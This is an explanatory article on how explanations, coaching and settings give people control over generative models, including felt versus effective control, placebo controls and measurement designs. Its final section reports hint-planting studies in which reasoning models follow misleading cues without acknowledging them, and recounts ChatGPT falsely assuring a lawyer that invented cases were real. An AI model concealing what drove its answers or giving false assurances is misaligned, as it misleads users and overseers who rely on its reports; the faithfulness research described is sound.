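# Explanations and coaching as ways for people to control generative models

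## Explanation, coaching and control: the basic ideas

A generative model produces text, images, code or other content, often differently each time for the same request. Most people steer one by typing a request in ordinary language, called a prompt, and judging the output. Interface designers have added explanations and coaching to give people more control over that output. An explanation is information about why the model produced an output or what it will do next. Coaching can mean that users correct or teach the model through feedback, examples or rules so that its later outputs change, or that the system offers suggestions, warnings or questions to help users make better requests. Whether people gain more control depends partly on what counts as control, since a person can feel in charge of a system but hardly influence it.

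### One draft, four ways to change it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to reply to a senior colleague's offer of a place on a project. The draft opens with "I'd be absolutely thrilled!" and the user wants it to sound less eager.

With a prompt alone, the user types "make it less eager" and gets a new draft. The draft may be right, or it may be curt, much shorter, or missing the sentence that accepted the offer. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewriting requests on models up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, and measured the reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary and length of the results. The models often changed the requested attribute too much or too little, and they also changed attributes the prompt hadn't mentioned. Rewording the prompt did little to help, even when it told the model to leave everything else alone.

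Now suppose the interface adds a note attributing the draft's enthusiastic tone to the word "excited" in the user's message. The user can delete the word and try again. If the model wrote the note, it is a self-explanation, an account of the model's own behaviour in ordinary language, and it may be wrong. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output its faithfulness. If the note is unfaithful, the user may delete a word that had no effect on the tone.

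Coaching the model would mean rewriting the opening line by hand and asking the system to keep that tone in work e-mail, or saving a rule against exclamation marks. ChatGPT has had a ready-made setting for this since December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The user picks More, Default or Less enthusiasm, and the choice carries over to new chats. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, describes "Less" as equally long and complete but calmer and more objective. Its sample answer begins "Interview preparation is generally improved by researching the company", which is calmer but also stiffer. Somebody who wanted a calm but friendly note would have to adjust a second setting, for warmth.

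Finally, the system could coach the user by asking, before it redrafts anything, whether "less eager" means fewer exclamation marks, a more formal tone, or less of a commitment to the project. The user may not have thought of the last possibility, and may now see that they were unhappy with the draft because they had not decided to say yes, not because of its tone.

### Felt control and effective control

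Effective control is how far a user's actions move the output towards what the user intended. It differs from the model's ability. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), participants saw an image and tried to reproduce it by prompting the model that had made it. The model could therefore produce the target, yet raters judged the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The study's image models are now old, but the distinction does not depend on them, because a model can get better at making pictures without getting better at making the one a user has in mind.

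Sense of control is the user's feeling of steering the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. They use the related terms in different ways. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, define the sense of agency as "the feeling of being in control of one's own actions and their outcomes". They distinguish it from the felt ability to direct the process, from ownership (the feeling that a work is one's own) and from authorship (the willingness to claim public credit for it). They ask people about agency because, they argue, nobody can calculate the feeling from who contributed what. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers, instead define agency as intending and directing, and control as the concrete means, such as commands and edits. So a reported gain in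 "agency" may not reflect any change in the output, and readers need to check what the researchers asked.

People's feeling of control can differ from their actual effect on the output in more than one way. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), people designed health apps with a generative model, and their sense of control depended less on whether the AI made design decisions than on whether those decisions fitted their intentions. A lucky guess by the model could therefore presumably feel much like control. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), on writers who work with AI, adds that people do not necessarily mind when they cannot connect an interface's controls to the generated text. The extreme case is a placebo control, a setting that makes users feel in control although it changes nothing.

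### Why control is hard

Clicking the Bold button in a word processor makes text bold. With a prompt, the user instead states the outcome and the model works out the steps, filling in whatever the request leaves open. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen named this "intent-based outcome specification". Weisz, He and colleagues at IBM point out in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) that it shifts control over the computation away from the user.

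The same request also gives varying outputs, so a user who changes one word and gets a better draft cannot tell whether the change caused the improvement. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, found that the value of one model's answers to a prompt varied between draws by about as much as a user would gain from picking the best-suited model for that prompt. Yet vague requests often don't produce varied results that would reveal their vagueness. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on short programming tasks with missing details. Depending on the model and benchmark, all ten samples behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks. In those cases the samples all followed one reading of the task, and nothing in them showed that there were others.

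The remaining difficulty lies with the user. Donald Norman's classic account of interaction describes a gulf of execution, the difficulty of finding out how to make a system do something, and a gulf of evaluation, the difficulty of understanding what it did. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) noticed that interface research had mostly taken for granted an earlier stage, when a person turns a goal into a definite intention. With a language model, that intention is nearly all the user supplies. They named the new problem the gulf of envisioning, meaning the distance between what a person initially has in mind and a prompt written by anticipating how the model could produce a good result.

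Their example is a retirement toast. "Write a toast for Taylor" will get a toast. A better prompt would mention that Taylor is a best friend, that the speech should last five minutes and include a humorous twist, and that Taylor is off to play golf. Three gaps stand between the two prompts:

- **Capability gap.** The user does not know how to set up the task so that the model can do it. A person who writes a toast makes dozens of choices along the way without ever listing them.
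- **Instruction gap.** The user knows what they want but not which words will get it, and small changes of wording can change the output a great deal.
- **Intentionality gap.** The user has skipped the planning, so there is no clear idea of the toast to hold the output against. It becomes hard to say whether the model could do better, or how.

Better feedback from the interface can narrow Norman's gulf of evaluation. It does much less for the intentionality gap, where users have not worked out what they want. Iteration helps only up to a point, because people fixate on the first version they see and refine it, even when they might have wanted something quite different.

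Fradkin and colleagues' study offers indirect evidence that plain instructions work fairly well once somebody knows what to ask for. When they added a description of a user's tastes to the prompt, the new answer beat the ordinary one in 68% of comparisons. However, those wins were predicted by a statistical model fitted to people's past votes, so no live users judged the steered answers, and a good part of the gain came from how users value links. The tastes also came from the statistical model, so nobody had to put their own preferences into words. In their survey of the field, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still list the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge. They expect progress to need both easier ways to guide outputs and models that better represent the user.

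*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kewenig et al., 2024) describes the same problem in psychological terms. Prompting, like a manager's job, requires a lot of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. People who write their own e-mail to a senior colleague adopt the right tone without thinking about it. To delegate the e-mail to a model, they must notice what tone they want, state it, and perhaps break the job into parts.

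When a draft comes back wrong, the user has to work out why. The prompt may have been vague, the settings may be off, the model may be bad at this kind of task, or it may have produced a poor output by chance. Each cause calls for a different next step. People often misjudge the cause. In one study that Tankelevitch and colleagues discuss, non-experts kept avoiding effective prompt designs even after the interviewer had shown them that the designs worked.

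Tankelevitch and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to support users' metacognition, for instance by helping them plan, which amounts to coaching. The other is to lower the metacognitive demand on users with explanations and customisable settings. The framework is persuasive, but the researchers mostly reinterpret studies that did not measure metacognition, and they leave direct tests to future work.

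### How an explanation could give control

*Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) describes agency as a sequence in which a person thinks ahead about what to do (forethought), acts, and observes the outcome. In this account, an explanation doesn't change the current output, but it improves the forethought behind the next action, which makes that action more likely to bring about what the person wants. In the e-mail case, the note about the word "excited" leaves the draft as it is but may help the person write a better request next time.

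It follows that an explanation needs a control to act through. Adenuga and Dodge take from earlier work four things that determine how much control a person has:

1. whether relevant actions are available;
2. how the person's actions relate to the outcome;
3. whether the person can predict what an action will do;
4. whether the person can trace an outcome to its cause.

An explanation can help with prediction and tracing, but it cannot create an action that the interface lacks. A user who learns why the draft gushes still can't steer the model any better if the only options are to copy the draft or discard it. Adenuga and Dodge therefore recommend combining explanations with controls, especially for "tinkerers", people who learn a system by trying things out. Some research interfaces combine the two through the model's internal activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier, reads a property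 such as the user's presumed age from the activations, and activation steering changes the output by adding a chosen direction to them during generation.

They allow that an explanation can be useful without a control. They imagine a ride-hailing app in which drivers can veto riders, and ask why the app should explain a veto to a rider who can do nothing about it. But they also think the case for explaining grows stronger as the rider gets more vetoes and waits longer. The explanation would then serve a purpose other than control, perhaps giving the rider grounds for a complaint.

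Adenuga and Dodge also don't assume that more controls always mean more agency. People who wipe their mouths by hand can choose the direction and how long to wipe. A Rube Goldberg machine that does the wiping gets the same result but gives them no control over it, and adding a start button lets them control only the timing. As designers add controls, Adenuga and Dodge expect the gains in agency to level off or even reverse once the interface overwhelms people. They drew this curve from reasoning, without data.

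That goes for the account as a whole, which rests on thought experiments and case studies in a short workshop paper. It also assumes that the explanation is accurate, whereas a false one would make forethought worse. Adenuga and Dodge concede that questionnaires capture only perceived agency. They would even allow placebo controls, like crosswalk buttons and the close-door buttons in lifts, if the stakes are low and there are real controls as well. They call this illusory agency.

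### Older roots, and what generation and agents changed

These ideas predate generative models. Direct manipulation, the tradition behind the graphical desktop, lets people act on visible objects and see the effect at once. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman, who championed direct manipulation, debated Pattie Maes, who favoured software agents that act on a person's behalf. Ziems and colleagues see this debate returning as language models move from assistant to collaborator, and they think the right amount of user control will vary with the task and the user's expertise.

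Coaching the model goes back to interactive machine learning, in which people correct a system and watch it change. Explanatory debugging, where users correct the reasons that a system displays, belongs to the same tradition. Flash Fill, a related spreadsheet feature, infers a text-processing formula from a few examples that the user types. Sarkar (2023) recounts in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* that its makers first hid the generated formula, but later showed it in some cases as an explanation that people could check and debug.

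Explainable AI developed around discriminative models, which sort, label or score their input. A bank clerk who sees "reject this loan" wants to know why before deciding whether to follow the recommendation. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. But a generated toast for Taylor has no correct label. Weisz and colleagues argue that older guidelines fit generative systems badly for this reason, and that "make clear why the system did what it did" may matter less to someone who only wants a good result. This is in tension with Adenuga and Dodge, but the two views can be reconciled, because a user who likes the draft doesn't need an explanation of it, while one who wants a different draft may need one.

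The IBM group answers with six principles, each with four strategies. Three reinterpret familiar concerns: design responsibly, design for mental models, and design for appropriate trust and reliance. The other three address variability, co-creation with the user, and imperfect output, which are particular to generation. Explanation appears under trust because the group decided during revision that explainability was a means, not an end. The strategies also include coaching in both directions, for example "teach the AI system about the user" and "help the user craft effective outcome specifications".

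Weisz and colleagues checked the principles with 18 design practitioners, who applied them to nine commercial products, and with two product teams. These checks show that designers can use the principles, but not that users of the resulting products gain control. Weisz and colleagues also make a distinction that has held up, between flaws in the output, such as bugs, and mismatches between what a user intends, what the prompt expresses and what the model produces. They write that better technology might remove the flaws, but the mismatches would remain.

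A mismatch has longer to grow with agents, because they carry out many steps before they report back. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied research agents that search the literature and write long answers. They collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers and picked out the conversations in which someone had rephrased a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 such cases, the final question contained information that the first had lacked, most often the scope, such as a period or a population. Because only conversations with rephrased questions were included, this is not a rate for all questions, but it shows what people leave out.

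Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions and gave the questions to three agents. The answers met the original need less well, but their citations supported the claims about as reliably as before. A reader who checked the references would have found little wrong, even though the report answered a somewhat different question. The agents filled the gaps with what they had learned in training, and often went ahead without asking even when they recognised that something was missing.

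## How to measure whether users are in control

A user of the research agents that Wen and colleagues studied could be satisfied with a well-cited answer to the wrong question. Measuring how much control an interface gives therefore means examining the output as well as the user's feelings, and even the feelings are hard to measure.

### Asking people

The usual method is a questionnaire. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, asked people who had just browsed a social media feed how far they agreed with "I felt in control" and with the statement that outside forces had determined what the feed showed. After the scores for the second statement were reversed, the answers correlated at only 0.36, which is low for questions meant to measure the same thing. The researchers suspect that people read "in control" in two ways. Someone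 who never touched a slider could agree because the slider was available, while someone who used it could mean that it had changed the feed. A questionnaire for a generative model could ask about these separately, for instance with "I was able to change the draft" and "The draft changed in the way I wanted".

Better wording doesn't solve every problem with agency ratings. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that the ratings may reflect what participants think the researcher wants to hear, and that asking the question might change the experience.

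In the study *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, 14 participants designed health apps with a generative model. They rated the statement "I felt genuinely in control of the design" 4.29 out of 5 on average. Yet one of them had asked for a chatbot that turned the bottom navigation bar into a text field, and got a standard chat window with a new label on the bar. Another wanted activity goals to adapt to holidays and illness. The tool added a "move goal multiplier" without being asked, and the participant objected that it should have asked first. A third asked for a leaderboard of step counts and was pleased to find an extra message about how many more steps would win third place. Both the multiplier and the message were unrequested, but only the message matched what the participant intended.

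Questions about ownership have a similar weakness, because people can adopt a model's idea and come to see it as their own. The researchers recommend keeping the full history of prompts and outputs, so that an analyst can distinguish what a participant requested from what the model introduced and the participant accepted.

### Inferring agency from the perception of time

Psychologists also have an indirect measure that doesn't require participants to think about control. When people do something deliberately and it has an effect, they tend to perceive the action and the effect as closer together in time than they really were. This is called intentional binding, or temporal binding.

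*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original procedure. Participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds. Two blocks of trials provide baselines. In one, participants press a key whenever they like and report where the hand was when they pressed it. In the other, they only hear a tone and report its time. In two further blocks, the key press causes the tone, and participants report the time of the press in one block and the tone in the other. If they report the press later than in the baseline and the tone earlier, they perceive the two events as closer together. The binding effect is the sum of the two shifts, so if the press seemed 15 milliseconds later and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier (invented numbers), the effect would be 60 milliseconds.

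In a quicker version, participants estimate the gap between the two events directly. This works better on busy screens, but it can't show which event has shifted.

The method is attractive because participants can't easily guess the answer a researcher hopes for, but psychologists disagree about what it measures. According to *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, researchers first thought that binding occurred only with intentional actions, but later experiments on adults found that a causal link was enough to produce it. Some studies have found stronger binding for a person's own actions than for somebody else's, and others have not. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* is more sceptical, citing recent experiments that found comparable binding where nobody intended anything and criticising the methods of the older studies that had tied binding to intention.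 *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* adds predictability, attention and perceptual certainty as possible causes.

In an interface test, then, a short perceived gap may mean only that the user thought a click caused a new draft, not that they got the draft they wanted. The timescale is also a problem, because these experiments typically use gaps of well under a second, whereas the tool in the health-app study took two to ten minutes to produce or revise a design.

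### When a computer acts on an instruction

In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (October 2026), Didion, Garaialde and Coyle used both kinds of measure to study whether people feel agency over what a computer does on their behalf and over the results.

In their first online experiment, a participant pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In half of the rounds the participant chose the direction with an arrow key, and in the other half they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. The 35 people in the analysis perceived the gap between key press and beep as shorter than it was, and the gap between voice and movement as longer than it was. Choosing the direction made no difference to these estimates.

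The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, was a small game, because a moving square doesn't matter much to participants. The voice now responded directly to the key press, and a ghost then moved left or right to win or lose ten points. People underestimated the gap between their key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds. They overestimated the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement by about 31 milliseconds, though that error was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Again, the estimates did not depend on who had picked the direction. But when the researchers asked participants directly how much they had caused the ghost's movement, those who had used the arrow keys mostly said they had caused it, and those who had used the space bar mostly did not, whether they had won or lost points.

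Didion and colleagues conclude that people immediately feel agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome, and that they see themselves as the cause of the outcome only when they reflect on it. The researchers suggest that designers who want users to take responsibility add some friction that makes people stop and think.

The timing results are less clear than this makes them sound. The researchers used a regression to adjust each estimate for the true length of the gap. The adjusted errors average roughly zero over all trials, so if the average error for one gap is below zero, the average for another must be above it. The results are therefore better evidence that the gaps differ than that binding occurred in one and not the other, although the researchers say the unadjusted errors in the first experiment looked similar. Participants also never estimated the whole time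 from their own instruction to the final result, because the last gap began with the computer's voice.

The second experiment could also mean that the plain question detected a real difference in control that the timing measure missed, since only people who used the arrow keys, not those who pressed the space bar, determined where the ghost went. But the question was easy to answer because people could see the ghost move left when they pressed left. Someone who moves a "creativity" slider and gets a different story has much less evidence of whether they controlled the result.

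### Feeling without influence

The classic evidence that people can feel control they don't have comes from *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975). Langer used the phrase to mean an unreasonably high expectation of personal success. In her best-known experiment, as described by Clark and Wohl (2021), office workers could buy a one-dollar lottery ticket with a picture of a football player on it. Twenty-seven buyers chose their ticket, and the experimenter gave the other 26 a ticket matched to one that somebody else had chosen. Just before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for more than $8 on average, while the others asked for about $2.

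This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) cites four experiments from 1995 that failed to replicate Langer's finding and a related one. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may ask a high price for a ticket without thinking it more likely to win, because they may simply like the player they picked or fear regretting the sale if the ticket wins. *Why are people reluctant to exchange lottery tickets* (1996) also attributed the reluctance to fear of regret, after ruling out the explanation that people overestimate their own ticket's odds.

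Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, who either chose among equivalent options or received one at random. In the first, people who picked their own lottery numbers rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and people with assigned numbers rated theirs at 5.45. Where choice did seem to raise confidence, the researchers attributed this to beliefs people already held. For example, someone who thinks the middle ticket is lucky will take it if allowed to choose, and will then report better odds than someone who was given the left one.

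So a choice alone probably doesn't make people feel they have influence. But an interface control, unlike a lottery ticket, has a label that leads people to expect an effect. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviews experiments in which such an expectation was enough to change people's judgements. For example, players found a game more immersive when they falsely believed that it adapted to their skill.

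Vaccaro and colleagues, in *The illusion of control* (2018), tested placebo controls on a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had control settings, whether the settings worked or acted at random. A placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed failed to meet their expectations, users often blamed themselves, even if the control had been random.

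Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with 762 American adults, who each browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical-looking slider that only shuffled them, and some had no setting. This time, providing a setting raised satisfaction by only about 0.13 points on the seven-point scale. Of the people given the sham slider, 28% used it, and their estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. A button that only swapped the first two threads did not raise satisfaction, so the small benefit seems to come from expecting a better feed rather than from clicking. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found an equally small effect.

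Hsu and colleagues offer one explanation for the gap between the two studies. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider brought up posts that people would otherwise have missed. If so, part of the original "placebo" effect was a real benefit. The same could easily happen with a generative model if a sham control triggers a new draft, since the user then has another one to choose from.

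Even a control that works can matter to people much more than its effect would suggest. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test, with money at stake. People could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule half of the forecasts, 73% did.

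A second experiment allowed smaller adjustments. When people couldn't adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively. The size of the limit hardly mattered to people, and those with a two-percentile limit adjusted by only 1.33 percentiles on average. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than people who could not, and those with a ten-percentile limit were about as satisfied as those with no limit. So if users say they prefer an adjustable system, we learn little about how much they can adjust it.

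Didion and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the opposite mismatch, in which a high level of computer assistance lowered people's sense of agency even when it helped them achieve their goals.

### Measuring the effect on the output

To measure effective control, researchers need to know what the user wanted before the user saw the result, because people are good at rationalising the result afterwards. Hsu and colleagues recall that participants in the 2018 study easily found reasons why posts that violated their expectations still fitted the setting.

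The most direct measure is how well the output matches a goal that the user stated beforehand. Researchers can assign the goal, as Vafa and colleagues did when they gave people an image to reproduce. This makes scoring easy, but participants skip the difficult step of working out what they want. Letting participants set their own goals is more realistic, but those goals may be vague and may change. One participant in *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* rejected the tool's progress bar for menstrual cycles and then happily accepted a display of cycle phases, which they "wouldn't have actually thought of". This might count as a failure if scored against the original goal. It makes sense to let participants revise their goals, to record when they do, and to score the output against both the original and revised goals.

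Raters should count unwanted side effects separately, because a score for the goal alone would miss unrequested changes like those Chang and colleagues found. A user can list in advance what must stay the same, such as the sentence in an e-mail that accepts an offer. Users won't think of everything, so raters should also compare the old and new versions for changes outside the list and ask the user which are unwelcome.

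Recovery from errors happens over several steps. A researcher can plant a mistake in a draft, then record whether the user notices it, how many attempts the repair takes and what else gets lost in the process. Time also matters. In the health-app study, long waits led several people to combine their changes into fewer prompts, which makes it harder to tell what each change did.

All these scores can improve without users gaining any more control. A better model may produce what the user wanted without help from the slider, and an unchanged model may produce it by luck on the next run. To measure the slider's effect, researchers have to rerun the same request without moving it.

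### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. An e-mail tool has an "enthusiasm" slider, and a user wants a calmer draft that still accepts the offer. Researchers generate 100 drafts with the slider lowered and 100 from the same request with the slider left where it was. Raters find the calmer tone in 80 of the first group and 55 of the second. The formula is a subtraction:

Effect of the control = share of outputs with the wanted change when the control is moved − share in reruns when it is not

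= 80/100 − 55/100 = 25 percentage points.

The user sees only the 80%. If the slider were disconnected, so that lowering it only reran the request, the draft would still come out calmer 55% of the time. A useless control would therefore seem to work more often than not, which may be why placebo controls are hard to detect in systems whose output varies anyway.

With 100 drafts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 12 to 38 points. With only 20 in each group and the same percentages, the interval would include zero. Most users try a slider only once or twice, which is too few tries to judge it. Researchers should report both shares along with the difference, because a control can't add more than five points if the reruns already succeed 95% of the time.

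Unwanted changes also appear in 30 of the 100 drafts with the slider lowered. This number has to be compared with the number in the reruns, where the slider wasn't moved. If 10 of the reruns have unwanted changes too, lowering the slider raises the rate by 20 percentage points, and if 30 do, it doesn't raise the rate at all. Raters also have to judge both tone and unwanted changes for each draft, because the separate totals show only that between 50 and 70 drafts have the calmer tone and no unwanted change.

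### A test with a sham control

A full test would measure both users' feeling of control and the control's actual effect in the same study. The control could be a slider like this one, a plan that users edit before the model starts, as in the Plan Mode study, or an adjustment to the model's internal state, as in the research interface DimSteer.

1. Before seeing any output, participants write down the change they want and what must stay the same.
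2. The researchers randomly give each participant a working control, a sham control that looks identical, or a plain "try again" button. The sham and the button both rerun the unchanged request.
3. Participants work towards their goal. They then rate how far they were able to influence the output and how far they actually did.
4. For each participant with a working control, the researchers generate many outputs with the control in its final position and equally many with it in its starting position, keeping the rest of the request the same.
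5. Raters who don't know which setting produced an output compare it with the written goal, counting wanted and unwanted changes.
6. Participants try to repair a draft with a planted error, using whichever control they have.

The rerun comparison in steps 4 and 5 measures effective control. The placebo effect is the difference in ratings between the sham and the "try again" button. Comparing the sham with no button would repeat the possible flaw in the 2018 feed study, because the sham group would both get extra drafts and believe the slider works. If participants rate the sham the same as the working control, the questionnaire is not detecting influence. The researchers should tell participants about the sham afterwards.

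### Whether the feeling is worth having anyway

Some would argue that feeling in control matters even when a user has little influence. Adenuga and Dodge note that people who don't feel in control may give up on a task. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, forecasters who could adjust a model were happier with it and more accurate, because they stopped relying on their own worse judgement. Greater freedom to adjust the model didn't help them, since in the second round of the third experiment, people who chose to adjust it within ten percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, and people who chose to adjust it freely were off by 20.3. Hsu and colleagues even imagine placebo controls that a user would endorse, such as a feed that ignores requests for more dieting videos from somebody with an eating disorder.

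But people act on the feeling of being in control. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which people with finer control over their personal information shared more of it. Similarly, a writer who trusts a sham "accuracy" setting might check fewer facts. Users who blame themselves when a control fails, as many did in Vaccaro and colleagues' study, may keep rewording a request when the problem is the slider. Hsu and colleagues also expect people to trust controls less once they find out that one is fake, perhaps so much less that they stop believing in settings that do work.

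Participants in the forecasting experiments knew exactly how far they could adjust the model, and had to type out the rule before they began. This small amount of control was enough to win them over. Because its limits were described accurately, the results don't show that an illusion of control is good enough, though some people read them that way.

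## What the model's explanations of itself can and cannot tell users

The forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments were told accurately what their control could do. A user who asks a chatbot why it wrote such an eager e-mail also gets an explanation, but can rarely tell whether it is accurate before acting on it.

### What an interface can show

An interface can account for an output in several ways, and each gives the user something different to do next.

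| Shown with the output | How the system produces it | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The model writes them as more text, either with the answer or when the user asks | Change the request, or check whether the reasons support the answer |
| Visible reasoning | A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers | Find the step that went wrong and correct it |
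| Sources | A search tool finds pages and the system links to them | Open the pages and compare them with the answer |
| Confidence figure | The system calculates it from the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers, or the model writes an estimate | Decide which answers to check |
| Contrast ("without the word 'excited', the draft would have been calmer") | The system reruns the request with the change, or the model guesses the result | Make the change |

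Other interfaces read an explanation from the model's internal activations instead of asking the model to write one.

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, argue that designers should judge an explanation by what a user can do with it. They ask how learning what activates neuron 2142 would help a schoolboy with his homework. Some useful explanations don't describe the model at all. In one of their examples, an AI tool recommends a price and lists the main factors behind its recommendation. A salesman quotes that price and loses the client. Knowing that over 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's price would have helped him more than the list of factors.

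### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons a model gives for its output aren't explanations in the usual sense. Explainable AI traditionally derives explanations from the workings of the model. For example, software can cover part of an image and measure how much the model's score changes. When a user asks a language model to explain its output, the model runs again and predicts, word by word, a text that fits the request. This second run can't look up the training data, parameters or activations behind the first output, so in Sarkar's view the new text can't reflect them.

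Asking for the answer and the reasons in the same prompt may lead to a better answer, but the reasons are still only predicted text. Sarkar calls them "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

Sarkar's main example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with citations invented by ChatGPT. One of them had tried to verify a citation by asking ChatGPT whether the case was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that legal databases such as Westlaw listed it. Sarkar considers it deceptive design to present such text as an explanation to someone who expects one, and proposes a disclaimer that the system cannot explain its own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against its answer.

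Sarkar thinks a model's explanations of itself can be useful as prompts for critical thinking. He also thinks users often don't need to know how the model works. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula is better off with an explanation of what the formula does, which they can compare with what they wanted.

The argument's weak point is its claim that no information about the first run can reach the second. The same parameters produce both texts, and in a continuing conversation the model draws on internal values computed from the earlier text. Some information about how it reached the answer could therefore carry over, and only experiments can show whether it does. Sarkar also wrote before reasoning models became common. The visible reasoning of these models comes before the answer and can influence it, so it might be more faithful than reasons written afterwards.

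### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

Researchers generally can't see everything that produced an answer, so they plant a known cause and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to show that cues such as an expert's suggested answer could sway models without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

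Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answers a question first without a hint and then with one that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option C or that the model itself chose C in an earlier conversation. If the answer switches to C, Young counts the hint as having influenced it. Another language model then judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

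Faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more faithful. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%.

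These percentages are uncertain because they depend on how the test was designed and scored. When Young used keyword rules and a panel of three other models as the judge, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place, with 68.3%, to first, with 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, and the test counts such a change as unfaithful if the model doesn't mention the hint. The test shows that visible reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer, but a designer can't use it to predict how often this will happen in a product.

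Users learn even less from an interface that shows only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion analysis, searched the models' reasoning and answers for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a misleading hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In 32.4% they appeared in both, and in 11.8% in neither. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B that followed a hint contained such words. The search is crude, since words like "source" and "evaluation" can occur for other reasons. The prompt also asked for exactly one option, which made discussion of a hint in the final answer less likely. Still, users have a better chance of finding out what influenced an answer if they can read the full reasoning.

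Hint tests become less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted hints change the newest models' answers less and less often, which leaves few cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's 2025 admission that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age. If age drove the diagnosis, reading the explanation should help someone predict the model's answer for a younger patient with the same symptoms. As Adenuga and Dodge argued, users need to make the same kind of prediction to control a model.

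They measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer's predictions go from 70% to 80% correct, the gain is 10/30, or one third.

Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, with other language models as the observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers predict its behavior, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. But in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped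 the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

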